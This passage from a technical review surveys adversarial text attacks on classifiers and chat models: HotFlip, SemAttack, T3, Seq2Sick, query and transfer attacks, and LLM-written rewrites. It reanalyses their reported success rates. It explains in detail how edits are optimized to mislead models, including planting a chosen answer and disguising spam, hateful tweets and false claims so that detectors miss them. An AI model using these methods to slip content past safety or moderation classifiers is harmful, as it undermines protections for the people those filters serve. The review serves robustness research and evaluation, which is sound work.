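*HotFlip* avoids the snapping problem by never leaving real text. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the token's place in the alphabet or vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Swapping token $a$ for token $b$ at position $i$ turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1, so a first-order estimate of the change in the model's loss $J$ is

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} = \big(e(b) - e(a)\big) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} J,$$

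where the second form follows from the chain rule when the model has an embedding for each token. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every swap.

To combine several swaps, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the most promising partial edits at each step and recomputes the gradient for each of them. With a beam of 10 and five swaps, this takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes. Checking the exact loss for every swap would take 700,000 forward passes for a 200-character text and an alphabet of 70. *White-to-Black* (2019), which trained a separate model on HotFlip's edits, still criticizes the amount of computation the search needs and the fact that HotFlip starts from scratch on every text, without using its earlier successes.

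SemAttack takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each, so it depends less than HotFlip on the loss changing linearly. But HotFlip estimates the effect of an actual replacement, while SemAttack's gradient may point away from every candidate replacement.

HotFlip succeeded on 98.2% of texts against a character-level classifier that sorted news into four topics. In one world news story, changing "a mood of optimism" to "a mooP of optimism" made the classifier label the story as science and technology news with 95% confidence. The word-level version was much less successful. It could only swap words that had a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and it could not replace very common words. Under those rules it found adversarial versions of 41 film-review sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

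*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) takes a third approach and optimizes a probability distribution over texts, represented by a matrix of numbers. The Gumbel-softmax technique turns those numbers into smooth approximations of one-hot vectors, so ordinary gradient descent works throughout. The attacker then draws texts from the optimized distribution.

### Results on English reviews and captions

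In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested SemAttack on a fine-tuned BERT classifier with 110 million parameters and on an LSTM classifier with a self-attention layer on top. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word. They adapted word-level HotFlip as a baseline. On Yelp, the targeted attack had to make the classifier rate one- and two-star reviews as five stars and all others as one star. On SNLI, it had to change the predicted label from "contradiction" or "neutral" to "entailment", and from "entailment" to "contradiction", by editing only the hypothesis, the sentence that may or may not follow from the caption.

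Each cell below gives the untargeted success rate, then the targeted one, in percent.

| Attack | Yelp, BERT | Yelp, LSTM | SNLI, BERT | SNLI, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 71.5 / 24.0 | 16.3 / 3.2 | 83.3 / 44.9 | 32.3 / 17.8 |
| SemAttack, typos | 42.4 / 9.3 | 67.2 / 49.4 | 21.2 / 10.2 | 53.8 / 33.4 |
| SemAttack, WordNet | 84.6 / 69.3 | 47.9 / 43.6 | 53.8 / 23.2 | 40.7 / 23.2 |
| SemAttack, contextual clusters | 91.3 / 79.7 | 67.3 / 56.5 | 90.2 / 69.7 | 76.5 / 63.8 |
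| SemAttack, all three | 97.6 / 93.8 | 88.1 / 84.0 | 92.6 / 72.6 | 86.2 / 68.5 |

Most of the gap between HotFlip's 71.5% and the 2% above probably comes from what the attack was allowed to do, though the models and datasets differ too. Wang and colleagues describe HotFlip as a method that may substitute any word in the vocabulary, and their targeted version changed 44.9% of the words in a review.

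The low success rates depend much more than the high ones on whether they count reviews the model already got wrong. SemAttack's untargeted rate on Yelp includes the 29.4% of reviews that BERT misjudged before the attack. If those stay wrong, the typo function's 42.4% means that it changed only about 18% of BERT's correct answers to wrong ones, while the combination changed about 97%. HotFlip's 16.3% against the LSTM doesn't fit this way of counting, because the LSTM gets 29.5% of the Yelp reviews wrong with no attack. Either HotFlip's edits corrected many of those mistakes, which would be odd for edits meant to cause them, or the 16.3% covers a different set of reviews.

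Wang and colleagues conclude that the LSTM is more robust than BERT. On Yelp, the combined attack's untargeted success rate is 9.5 points lower against the LSTM, and the attack had to change 19.2% of the words, compared with 4.3% for BERT. In an average review of 135 words, that is about 26 words compared with six. On SNLI, the combined attack changed 39% of the words for the LSTM, so its 86.2% success rate is not comparable to one achieved with a single substitution.

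### Why a chosen wrong answer is harder

On Yelp reviews, the untargeted attack on BERT using only typos succeeded more than four times as often as the targeted one. Part of the gap arises because the untargeted success rate includes reviews that BERT already misjudged. The chosen targets also make the targeted attack harder. If BERT rates a four-star review as five stars, that counts as an untargeted success, while the targeted attack has to lower the rating to one star.

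Better candidates narrow the gap, from 33 points for typos to 15 for WordNet, 12 for the contextual clusters and 4 for all three together. The attack has to make more edits to achieve this. The combined targeted attack changed 10.2% of the words in a Yelp review, or about 14 words, compared with six for the untargeted attack.

On SNLI the gap is still 20 points with all three functions, although there are only two wrong answers. Hypotheses average seven words, which leaves few words to change, but length can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also attacked the premise, a caption that averages 13 words, and the success rates against BERT were lower, at 72.7% untargeted and 46.1% targeted. BERT may rely more on the hypothesis than on the premise, though the experiment doesn't test that directly.

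On one of the Chinese datasets, the typo attack reached 88.3% in the targeted run but only 86.0% in the untargeted run. Every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, so the untargeted search must have missed some errors it could have found.

### Why the best function changes

BERT withstood typos much better than the LSTM did. The obvious explanation is that BERT reads a misspelled word in pieces, but the design of the attack may also have contributed. SemAttack compares candidates by their embeddings, and its formula requires each candidate to be a single vocabulary entry. A misspelling that BERT's tokenizer splits into pieces has no embedding of its own. The successful typo edits that Wang and colleagues print are consistent with this, since they all produce real words: "for" becomes "tor", "got" becomes "hot", "best" becomes "bet" and "liked" becomes "lied". The typo function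 may therefore have had far fewer usable candidates against BERT than its average of about five suggests.

*Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) describes an attack that replaces subword tokens directly. It splits a vulnerable word into tokens in a way that helps the attack, then uses the Gumbel-softmax to search for replacements, penalizing those that look different from the original or change its length. BERT's apparent resistance to SemAttack's typos is therefore weak evidence that BERT handles misspellings well.

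The Chinese results support this reading. In Chinese, a "typo" is a different whole character with its own embedding, and typos become one of the strongest functions against BERT instead of the weakest. THUNews contains news headlines in 14 categories, and the WeChat data contains descriptions of financial accounts in 11. The attack usually targeted "technology news" on THUNews and "bank" on the WeChat data.

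| Attack on Chinese BERT | THUNews | WeChat finance |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 81.4 / 40.4 | 95.2 / 0.0 |
| SemAttack, typos | 96.6 / 81.7 | 86.0 / 88.3 |
| SemAttack, WordNet | 15.6 / 3.6 | 32.8 / 24.5 |
| SemAttack, contextual clusters | 95.0 / 78.3 | 96.8 / 96.4 |
| SemAttack, all three | 99.0 / 92.1 | 98.7 / 98.0 |

WordNet does very poorly because its Chinese version has synonyms for so few tokens. Its 15.6% on THUNews is below the 18.2% of headlines that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, so the counting problem also appears here. HotFlip fooled the WeChat classifier on 95.2% of descriptions but never made it predict "bank".

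WordNet also does worse on SNLI than on Yelp, which may be partly because shorter texts offer fewer possible edits. At 2.38 synonyms per word, a 135-word review offers about 320 single-word edits, while a seven-word hypothesis offers about 17. The contextual clusters offer only about 31 for the hypothesis but still reach 90.2%, possibly because they propose different things of the same kind as well as synonyms. In the published SNLI examples, a man's red shirt becomes golden and the arrows on a sign become swords. The correct answers stay the same in both cases, but the search doesn't check for this.

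Some of the other examples are fair. When "smashed" replaces "hit" in "Four boys are about to be hit by an approaching wave", BERT changes its prediction and classifies the caption as implying that the wave missed them.

### Settings that move the numbers

The choice of $c$ and $\kappa$ affects the attack's results. With $\kappa$ fixed at 10, Wang and colleagues tried $c$ from 1 to 10,000 on Yelp and found the highest targeted success at 100. Beyond that, success fell while the number of edits stayed high. With $c$ fixed at 100, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 15 made little difference to success but greatly increased the number of edits. The sample command published with their code sets $c$ to 10 and $\kappa$ to 0, which aren't the paper's Yelp settings, so anyone who copies it runs a somewhat different attack.

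The choice of norm involves a tradeoff between how often the attack succeeds and how few characters it changes. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up absolute values and tends to push many of them to exactly zero. In a test on Chinese headlines with $c$ and $\kappa$ both set to 10, the targeted attack succeeded 94.5% of the time with the $\ell_2$ norm, changing three characters on average, and 79.7% of the time with $\ell_1$, changing two. Wang and colleagues let the attack use the entire vocabulary in this test, so these success rates are for an attack with no constraint to preserve meaning.

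Success also depends on the target class. With "technology news" as the target, the same unrestricted attack succeeded on 94.5% of headlines. When the target was the next class on the list, it succeeded on 90.3% and had to change 4.5 characters instead of three. Technology and entertainment were the easiest classes to reach, and lottery news was the hardest. Horoscope headlines were the easiest to push out of their class, and sports headlines were the hardest. Wang and colleagues chose technology for the main experiment because it gave the highest success rate, so an attacker targeting a harder class, such as lottery news, should expect less than the 92.1% on THUNews.

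Wang and colleagues count up to 100 rounds per text for SemAttack, compared with hundreds of queries for TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK. This comparison slightly overstates SemAttack's efficiency, because each round needs a backward pass as well as a forward pass, and a lookup in the contextual clusters takes about 2.6 seconds in English. SemAttack is more efficient mainly because one gradient covers every word in the text at once, while the other two attacks test words one at a time.

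### T3 writes a new sentence

*T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) optimizes an extra sentence and places it next to the original text, which it leaves unchanged. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a sentence into vectors and the other reconstructs the sentence from them. This autoencoder processes the sentence along its dependency tree, which records which word depends on which.

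1. The attack starts from a seed sentence. For a review, this can be any sentence that the review already contains.
2. The encoder works from the leaves of the tree, which are the words, up to the root, whose vector represents the sentence as a whole.
3. The attack adds a perturbation to these vectors and minimizes its size plus $c$ times a targeted term of the same form as SemAttack's.
4. The decoder writes a new sentence along the same tree.

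T3 can change the whole sentence by perturbing the root of the tree, or individual words by perturbing the leaves. It uses the decoder rather than candidate sets to get back to real words, and the tree is meant to keep the sentence grammatical. Choosing the most probable word at each node has no gradient, so T3 uses a blend of words during the search, gradually sharpens the blend, and picks definite words only at the end.

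The word-level version made BERT give the opposite extreme rating to 99.0% of Yelp reviews, and did the same to the LSTM for 95.6%. The sentence-level version was weaker, leaving BERT with an accuracy of 36.3%, compared with 0.7% for the word-level version. But people who compared the two preferred the sentence-level text about two times out of three. Both versions also lowered readers' accuracy on the reviews, which fell from 95% to 82%. This is a bigger drop than the claim that the texts barely affect human judgement would suggest.

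T3's tree structure seems to matter. Wang and colleagues also attacked BiDAF, an older reading-comprehension model, using a version of T3 with an ordinary autoencoder that processes words in sequence. That version reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 60.0% to 51.3%, while the tree autoencoder with word-level perturbations reduced it to 15.0%. The tree autoencoder also reconstructed sentences better, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from using grammar and how much from having a better autoencoder.

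### Targets when the output isn't a label

A reading-comprehension model for SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, answers by marking a stretch of the paragraph. It produces two sets of logits, one for where the answer starts and one for where it ends. T3 therefore adds up two attack terms:

$$f = \sum_{j \,\in\, \{\text{start},\,\text{end}\}} \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t_j} Z_j(i) - Z_j(t_j),\; -\kappa\Big),$$

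where $Z_j(i)$ is the logit for position $i$ and $t_j$ is the position the attacker wants.

Targeted attacks can be position-targeted or answer-targeted. In a position-targeted attack, the model must select a particular place in the added sentence, but the optimizer may change the words there. In an answer-targeted attack, those words are also fixed, and in the experiments they were "Donald Trump". When asked who ended a BBC series in 1989, the model should have named the channel's controller. After T3 added "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", the model answered "Donald Trump" instead.

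BERT's F1 score fell from 88.6 to 33.2 under the position-targeted attack and to 47.3 under the answer-targeted one. The larger drop under the position-targeted attack is expected because that attack can use more words. In the word-level test of targeted success, BERT gave exactly the planted answer to 43.4% of questions and BiDAF to 71.2%. With a universal trigger, a single string of tokens meant to work on every paragraph, the rates were 1.4% for BERT and 21.2% for BiDAF.

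Much of T3's success depends on the seed, the text from which the optimization starts. T3 uses handwritten rules to turn the question into a statement containing the fake answer, so "Who ended the series in 1989?" becomes "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989". With this kind of seed, BERT's exactly correct answers fell from 81.2% to 29.3%. With a random seed and the same number of optimization steps, they fell only to 67.9%.

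Models that generate text are even harder to attack, because a summarizer or translator can produce practically any sentence, and trying to force one exact sentence would usually be hopeless. In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) instead counted an attack as successful if every word on the attacker's list appeared somewhere in the output. Even one word can matter. For example, if a German translation says *verhaftet* ("arrests") instead of *hilft* ("helps"), it reports that a policeman arrests protesters when the original says he helps them.

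For each keyword $k$, the loss takes the output position where the keyword comes closest to winning:

$$L = \sum_{k \in K} \min_{t} \; \max\Big(-\epsilon,\; \max_{y \neq k} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k)}\Big).$$

Here $z_t^{(y)}$ is the logit of word $y$ at position $t$, and $\epsilon$ has the same role as $\kappa$. Two keywords could be assigned to the same position, so the attack blocks any position that a keyword already occupies.

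Cheng and colleagues also tested the simplest way of returning to words, optimizing freely and replacing the result with the nearest real words only at the end. It failed on all 100 texts they tried because the optimum was too far from any word for the nearest words to have the intended effect. Seq2Sick therefore makes this replacement after every step, as SemAttack later did, and penalizes distance from the nearest word. To limit the number of edits, it replaces the plain norm with $\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2$, where $\delta_i$ is the perturbation of word $i$. This "group lasso" pushes a word's entire perturbation to zero or keeps it, whereas an $\ell_1$ norm acts on individual numbers within an embedding.

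| Keywords required | Summaries (Gigaword): success | Words changed, of 30 | Translations: success | Words changed, of 11.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 2.0 | 100% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 96.5% | 5.0 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 43.0% | 8.9 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

The models here are LSTMs. Cheng and colleagues report that the success rate for one keyword was 17% lower against a transformer, the type of network BERT is.

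The edits are often drastic. To get "police arrest" into a summary about food shortages, the attack changed "north korea is entering its fourth winter" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". A summarizer that then mentions police and arrests is arguably summarizing its input correctly. Cheng and colleagues defend the edits with a test in which a sentiment classifier's prediction changed on only 2.2% of sentences. But a sentence about detectives can be just as neutral in tone as one about North Korea, so the test is weak evidence that the edits preserve meaning.

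### How far a worst case reaches

A white-box attack's success rate is a lower bound on how vulnerable a model is to a given set of edits, because a longer or better search might find errors the attack missed. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how success changes with the amount of search. They fine-tuned open Pythia and Qwen2.5 models to classify texts, then attacked them by adding a short string of tokens. The main attack improved this string with gradient-guided swaps, much as HotFlip does. Success rose smoothly with the computing power used for the attack, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless that computing power is also reported.

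The same experiments show that a result on one model may not hold for another. On IMDB film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model, with 7.6 million parameters, almost every time, and the largest, with about 12 billion, less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, going from 124 million parameters to 6.7 billion made the model easier to attack. Size made no visible difference when the task was to pick the longer of two words. Howe and colleagues found less variation across the Qwen2.5 models, where larger models seemed more robust on film reviews but not on spam. SemAttack's 97.6% on Yelp was likewise measured on one fine-tuned BERT, and the figure for a larger successor can't be safely guessed from BERT's age or size.

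The 97.6% doesn't measure everyday reliability either. SemAttack uses the gradient to pick the six or so words it changes out of 135, while a customer who mistypes a word or prefers a synonym doesn't choose words that way. A model could fail on nearly every text under this search and still handle almost all of the same edits correctly when they occur by chance.

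## Experiments with output access or none

An attacker who can't read a model's gradients can either query the model and learn from its outputs, or attack a different, accessible model and try the resulting texts on the target.

### Searching by query

BERT-ATTACK uses the same kind of greedy search as TextFooler, replacing words in order of importance. If $f_y(x)$ is the score of the correct label $y$ for a text $x$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without its $i$-th word, the importance of that word is

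$$I_i = f_y(x) - f_y(x_{\setminus i}).$$

To measure a word's importance, TextFooler deletes it, while BERT-ATTACK replaces it with a mask token. Each attack then substitutes one word at a time, querying the model on every candidate replacement. If no candidate changes the model's answer, the attack keeps the one that lowers the correct label's score most and moves to the next word.

For a text of $n$ words, the attack makes at most $1 + n + mK$ queries if it tries to replace $m$ words with at most $K$ candidates for each. This is consistent with the 166 queries that Jin and colleagues report for TextFooler on short film reviews. Ranking the 20 or so words of a review takes about 20 queries, and the remaining 145 are enough to try all 50 candidates for about three words, which is roughly how many TextFooler changed.

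A greedy search fixes one replacement at a time and never revisits it, so it can miss a pair of replacements that barely affect the score separately but change the answer together. SememePSO, by Zang and colleagues, uses a particle swarm to search with many versions of the text at once. In each round, the attack queries the model on every version and records the best form that each version has had so far and the best form in the whole swarm. It then copies some words into each version from that version's own best form and some from the swarm's, and makes random substitutions to stop the versions from becoming identical. With 60 versions and 20 rounds, scoring alone would take 1,200 queries.

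Another approach is to learn how to search. *Modeling Adversarial Attack on Pre-trained Language Models as Sequential Decision Making* (Fang et al., 2023) trains a policy that uses the current text to choose a word and its replacement. Individual steps can't be scored as they are made, because the outcome is only known at the end. The policy is therefore trained with reinforcement learning, which makes the choices in successful sequences more likely. This moves much of the search effort from attacking each text to training the policy.

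### Training a copy of the target

SemAttack needs gradients, so Wang and colleagues adapted it to targets that expose only their confidence scores. They trained a student model to reproduce the target's scores, ran the white-box attack on the student, and tried the resulting texts on the target. TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK queried the target directly. Each cell gives the untargeted success rate, then the targeted one, in percent.

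| Attack | Yelp, BERT | Yelp, LSTM | SNLI, BERT | SNLI, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84.7 / 48.6 | 17.5 / 5.7 | 73.2 / 30.8 | 52.9 / 24.2 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 95.4 / 71.1 | 65.0 / 24.7 | 88.9 / 61.8 | 62.8 / 36.9 |
| SemAttack, all three functions | 67.5 / 72.4 | 74.1 / 67.0 | 63.9 / 40.5 | 75.4 / 57.0 |

SemAttack's untargeted success rate against BERT on Yelp was 97.6% in the white-box setting and 30 points lower when the attack went through a student model. The drop was larger in Chinese, from 99.0% to 58.6% on news headlines and from 98.7% to 54.5% on the WeChat descriptions. The count of at most 100 rounds per text excludes the queries needed to train the student.

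BERT-ATTACK has a higher untargeted success rate than SemAttack against BERT on both datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its 48 candidates per word, some of which are antonyms. That may be part of the reason, but BERT-ATTACK also tests every edit on the real target, while SemAttack tests edits on the student and tries the result on the target only at the end. Against the LSTM on Yelp, SemAttack has the higher rate, but it changed 30.6% of the words, compared with 2.2% for BERT-ATTACK.

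SemAttack's targeted rate against BERT on Yelp is higher than its untargeted rate. This is possible because the two rates come from separate runs with different texts. The targeted run changed 11.7% of the words, compared with 4.0% in the untargeted run. A text that barely fools the student may not fool a slightly different model, and the extra edits probably gave the targeted texts a larger margin.

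### Texts made without querying the target

In the zero-query test, Wang and colleagues gave three stronger models SNLI texts they had made to attack BERT. Two were versions of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT with a modified attention mechanism, and the third used FreeLB, a defence that trains a model on perturbed word embeddings. All three classified more than 92% of the clean texts correctly.

| Attack on BERT | DeBERTa-Large | DeBERTa-XXLarge-v2 | FreeLB |
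|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 83.2 / 57.1 | 86.4 / 57.1 | 63.0 / 31.5 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 84.4 / 36.6 | 83.4 / 37.2 | 65.6 / 31.1 |
| SemAttack, typos | 88.1 / 58.3 | 90.5 / 65.5 | 71.4 / 26.2 |
| SemAttack, WordNet | 82.1 / 53.7 | 86.8 / 58.4 | 63.2 / 32.6 |
| SemAttack, contextual clusters | 80.3 / 33.6 | 80.6 / 38.7 | 66.7 / 32.7 |
| SemAttack, all three | 83.0 / 41.2 | 82.7 / 42.9 | 64.3 / 32.2 |

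Typos have the highest untargeted success rate on every model. The combined version was the strongest in the white-box tests, but here its targeted success rate is 14 to 16 points below TextFooler's against the DeBERTa models and less than a point above it against FreeLB. The larger DeBERTa is no safer than the smaller one. The model trained with FreeLB does better than both, but Wang and colleagues don't say which model they used, so some of its advantage could come from the underlying model.

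Typos had been the weakest function against BERT itself. They reached only 21.2% on SNLI, and BERT already misclassified 17.1% of the texts before the attack. This makes their 90.5% success rate against a more accurate model hard to believe, unless the transfer test used only texts that had already fooled BERT. It probably did, but this is an inference from the numbers, since neither the description of the experiment nor the appendix on its setup states it.

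If that is right, 90.5% of the altered texts that fool BERT also fool DeBERTa. Multiplying this rate by the attack's success rate on BERT gives an estimate of how often an attacker who starts from an ordinary text ends up with one that fools both models.

| SemAttack function | Success on BERT | Transfer to DeBERTa-XXLarge-v2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 21.2% | 90.5% | 19% |
| WordNet | 53.8% | 86.8% | 47% |
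| Contextual clusters | 90.2% | 80.6% | 73% |
| All three | 92.6% | 82.7% | 77% |

The order is now reversed, with typos last, and even 19% is probably an overestimate. If the texts BERT already got wrong stayed wrong, typos changed only about 4% of all texts from right to wrong. If only those texts went into the transfer test, the product is below 4%. Typos therefore rarely fool BERT, but those that do nearly always fool DeBERTa too. Some of these edits may have changed the right answer, since SemAttack's typos against BERT tend to be other real words.

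The choice of surrogate also affects how well texts transfer. On Yelp, Wang and colleagues found that texts the contextual function made against the LSTM fooled BERT 81.2% of the time, while those made against BERT fooled the LSTM only 36.0% of the time. They take this as further evidence that the LSTM is more robust and conclude that texts made against a robust model transfer better.

The amount of editing could explain much of the difference. In the white-box tests, the contextual function changed 15.1% of the words in a review to fool the LSTM and 4.7% to fool BERT. The LSTM also misclassifies 29.5% of Yelp reviews with no attack, so if the test covered all reviews, the texts made against BERT raised its error rate only to 36.0%. Typos, the best function in the SNLI test, had the lowest untargeted rate of the attacks from the LSTM to BERT, at 32.5%.

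### From BERT to chat models

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on adversarial texts made against other models. It began with AdvGLUE, the human-filtered benchmark for which Wang and colleagues had kept only around 10% of the generated texts.

GPT-4 answered 78.18% of the AdvGLUE texts correctly, compared with 67.37% for GPT-3.5 and 65.77% for the best model on the benchmark's leaderboard. The leaderboard model was more accurate than GPT-4 on the clean texts, but its accuracy fell by 26.89 points on the adversarial ones, while GPT-4's fell by about 9. Adding a warning about adversarial attacks to the prompt made almost no difference to GPT-4's score, which was then 78.41%.

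Edits to single words transferred less well than changes to whole sentences. Against GPT-4, word-level attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time and sentence-level attacks 31.6%. Against GPT-3.5, the rates were 27.5% and 42.3%. GPT-4 made no errors on the texts with distracting sentences in the style of Jia and Liang.

The attacks also made GPT-3.5 give more answers outside the permitted list. With the prompt that included the warning, the share of such answers rose from 2.62% on clean texts to 9.82% on adversarial ones. GPT-3.5 often replied that the sentence was jumbled or unclear. GPT-4 rarely did this, but it sometimes called the sentiment "neutral" when the prompt allowed only "positive" or "negative".

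All of these texts targeted BERT-like models. For a harder test, Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE++ by attacking three open chat models: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. They used five word-level attacks: TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, SememePSO and SemAttack. In place of a classifier's logits, they used the probability of each label's word given the prompt:

$$f(x')_y = p(\text{word for label } y \mid \text{prompt}, x').$$

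An attack can then lower the probability of "positive" and raise that of "negative" much as it would with a fine-tuned classifier. The finished texts went to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 unchanged. Average robust accuracy over the six test sets, in percent, was:

| | AdvGLUE | Made against Alpaca | Made against Vicuna | Made against StableVicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.18 | 55.64 | 58.99 | 63.34 |
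| GPT-3.5 | 67.37 | 49.23 | 50.42 | 59.73 |

Texts made against Alpaca were the most effective, although Alpaca is the smallest of the three surrogates. Its developers had trained it on answers from GPT-3.5, so it may have inherited some of that model's weaknesses, much as a student model does in distillation. *DecodingTrust* doesn't test this explanation.

GPT-4's average accuracy fell from 78.18% on AdvGLUE to 55.64% on the texts made against Alpaca, but the change varied widely across tasks. On film reviews (SST-2), accuracy rose from 69.92% to 77.17%. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions have the same meaning, it fell from 92.18% to 23.14%. QQP accounts for half of the average fall, and without it GPT-4's average goes from 75.4% to 62.1%.

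GPT-4's score of 23% is far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so it must have given the answer marked wrong fairly consistently. One possible reason is that the edits often made that answer correct. If an attack replaces a key word in one of two equivalent questions, they may no longer mean the same thing. Wang and colleagues don't describe a human filter for AdvGLUE++ like the one for AdvGLUE.

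The reported performance drop also needs a correction. For GPT-4 on the Alpaca texts, it is 31.97 points, which is exactly 87.61 minus 55.64. But 87.61% is GPT-4's accuracy on the clean texts behind AdvGLUE. AdvGLUE++ is based on a different selection of clean texts, on which GPT-4's accuracy could be higher or lower. Taken at face value, the reported drop gives a performance drop rate of 36.5%.

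### Which attack transfers best, and how many texts are behind it

The best attack depends on the surrogate. These are the success rates in percent, averaged over the tasks and over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Attack | Alpaca | Vicuna | StableVicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 30.32 | 39.90 | 37.90 |
| TextFooler | 42.44 | 60.91 | 33.00 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 52.47 | 56.77 | 40.50 |
| SememePSO | 44.32 | 57.68 | 32.49 |
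| SemAttack | 56.08 | 40.64 | 44.31 |

SemAttack ranks first with Alpaca and StableVicuna but second to last with Vicuna, where TextFooler ranks first. Against GPT-4 alone, BERT-ATTACK is slightly ahead of SemAttack even with Alpaca, at 52.3% to 50.9%.

Some of the cells behind these averages contain very few texts. Wang and colleagues highlight BERT-ATTACK's 100% success rate against GPT-3.5 on MNLI-mm, with Vicuna as the surrogate. MNLI-mm is the part of MNLI whose sentences come from sources absent from MNLI's training data. They list 502 texts for this task and surrogate but don't break them down by attack. The breakdown can be worked out from the published percentages. For example, 38.46% is 5 out of 13. The counts below add up to 502 and reproduce every percentage, including the overall robust accuracy.

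| Attack on Vicuna, MNLI-mm | Texts | GPT-4 wrong | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 13 | 5 (38.46%) | 10 (76.92%) |
| TextFooler | 17 | 13 (76.47%) | 15 (88.24%) |
| BERT-ATTACK | 4 | 2 (50.00%) | 4 (100.0%) |
| SememePSO | 11 | 9 (81.82%) | 9 (81.82%) |
| SemAttack | 457 | 315 (68.93%) | 365 (79.87%) |

The 100% success rate is four texts out of four. An attack with a true success rate of 50% would get that result one time in 16. SememePSO's 81.82%, the highest rate against GPT-4 in this table, is nine out of eleven. The other figure that *DecodingTrust* highlights, SemAttack's 89.2% against GPT-4 on QQP with Alpaca as the surrogate, works out to 347 of 389 texts. That is a much larger sample, but QQP is the task on which the correct answers are most doubtful.

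The averages give a cell with four texts the same weight as one with 457, but this does not affect the ranking for Vicuna. The same reconstruction for the other tasks suggests that, with every text weighted equally, TextFooler still ranks first against GPT-4, fooling it about 51% of the time compared with about 28% for SemAttack. The published averages are 57% and 35%.

The small counts also suggest that AdvGLUE++, like SemAttack's transfer test, kept only texts that had fooled the surrogate model, in this case Vicuna. Wang and colleagues started from 1,000 sentence pairs on MNLI-mm, and BERT-ATTACK contributed only four texts. If so, BERT-ATTACK almost never worked against Vicuna, and its perfect transfer rate would be of little use to an attacker. SemAttack had a lower transfer rate but contributed about a hundred times as many texts. On QQP, the 1,000 source pairs led to 5,701 texts against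 Vicuna, so many of those must be versions of the same pair, and there is less evidence than the total implies.

### Language models that write the attack

Newer attacks use a language model to edit the text. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested two automated systems in which a model rewrites a text, receives feedback on whether the target's label changed, and tries again for up to eight rounds. In the dynamic system, several instances of the model divide the work of analysing the target's decision, planning the changes and writing the new text, while in the static system one instance does all three. In both, another instance rates the rewrite's similarity to the original from 1 to 10, and the attack counts as a success only if the label changes and the rating is high enough.

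The targets were GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both from 2024, so the results predate today's models. Each target classified 100 texts per dataset, or 300 for the second spam dataset, and Sultana and colleagues attacked only the texts it classified correctly. In the main test, the same model served as attacker and target. Each table cell lists the dynamic system's attack success rate in percent, then the static system's.

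| Original texts | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 63.5 / 74.0 | 51.5 / 25.3 |
| Other spam | 61.3 / 75.4 | 47.4 / 44.1 |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 98.9 / 89.7 | 96.8 / 92.0 |
| Toxic comments | 86.0 / 60.0 | 75.0 / 75.0 |
| False political claims | 100 / 100 | 65.5 / 63.1 |

PromptAttack, whose instructions are fixed in advance, succeeded on at most 1.2% of the same texts. Sultana and colleagues take this as a sign that recent models withstand small, unguided changes. Their own systems respond to feedback and can rewrite the whole text, so the comparison is also between small edits and almost unlimited ones.

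The dynamic system cost about 7 cents per text with GPT-4o, and the static one 1.5 cents. *DecodingTrust* budgeted $40 to run the 11,484 texts made against Alpaca through GPT-4, or about a third of a cent each. Making a text costs more because it takes repeated queries, while testing a finished one on another model takes only one.

When GPT-4o wrote the attacks against Llama-3-70B, the dynamic system succeeded on 48% to 93% of the texts, depending on the dataset. The attacker still queried Llama for its labels, so this wasn't a transfer test. To test transfer, Sultana and colleagues gave the successful texts to other classifiers, using a general-purpose one for spam and false political claims and specialized ones for toxic comments and hateful tweets. The texts written with Llama fooled these classifiers 82% to 100% of the time, and those written with GPT-4o 68% to 100%.

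These rates are again conditional. GPT-4o recognized 99 of the 100 spam messages, and the dynamic system disguised 51 of those 99. Of the 51, 44 also fooled the general-purpose classifier, which is a transfer rate of 86% but only 44% of the 99 messages attacked. The same classifier missed about 10% of the original messages, so it might have missed some of the 44 even without the rewriting. The tests used separate classifiers, so they don't show how well the texts would transfer from one chat model to another.

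A bigger problem is that the rewritten texts may no longer deserve their original labels. Sultana and colleagues read the results and found that hateful and toxic texts had often become less aggressive, and that spam messages had often lost their links and phone numbers. Many of the static system's spam texts against Llama kept only fragments of the original, but the similarity checker still scored them highly. One original text falsely claimed that a congressman was responsible for a federal loan guarantee to Solyndra, a solar company that failed. In the rewrite, he only supported the guarantee, which could be true even though the original claim is false.

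Automatic similarity scores don't settle whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning. The tweets rewritten by Llama had an average cosine similarity to the originals of only 0.10 under the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses as a filter. Sultana and colleagues argue that such scores are unreliable, citing two sentences that score 0.82 even though one calls a project "a complete success" and the other calls it "a complete failure". The language model they used as a checker correctly rated that pair 1 out of 10, but the same kind of checker had approved the Solyndra rewrite.

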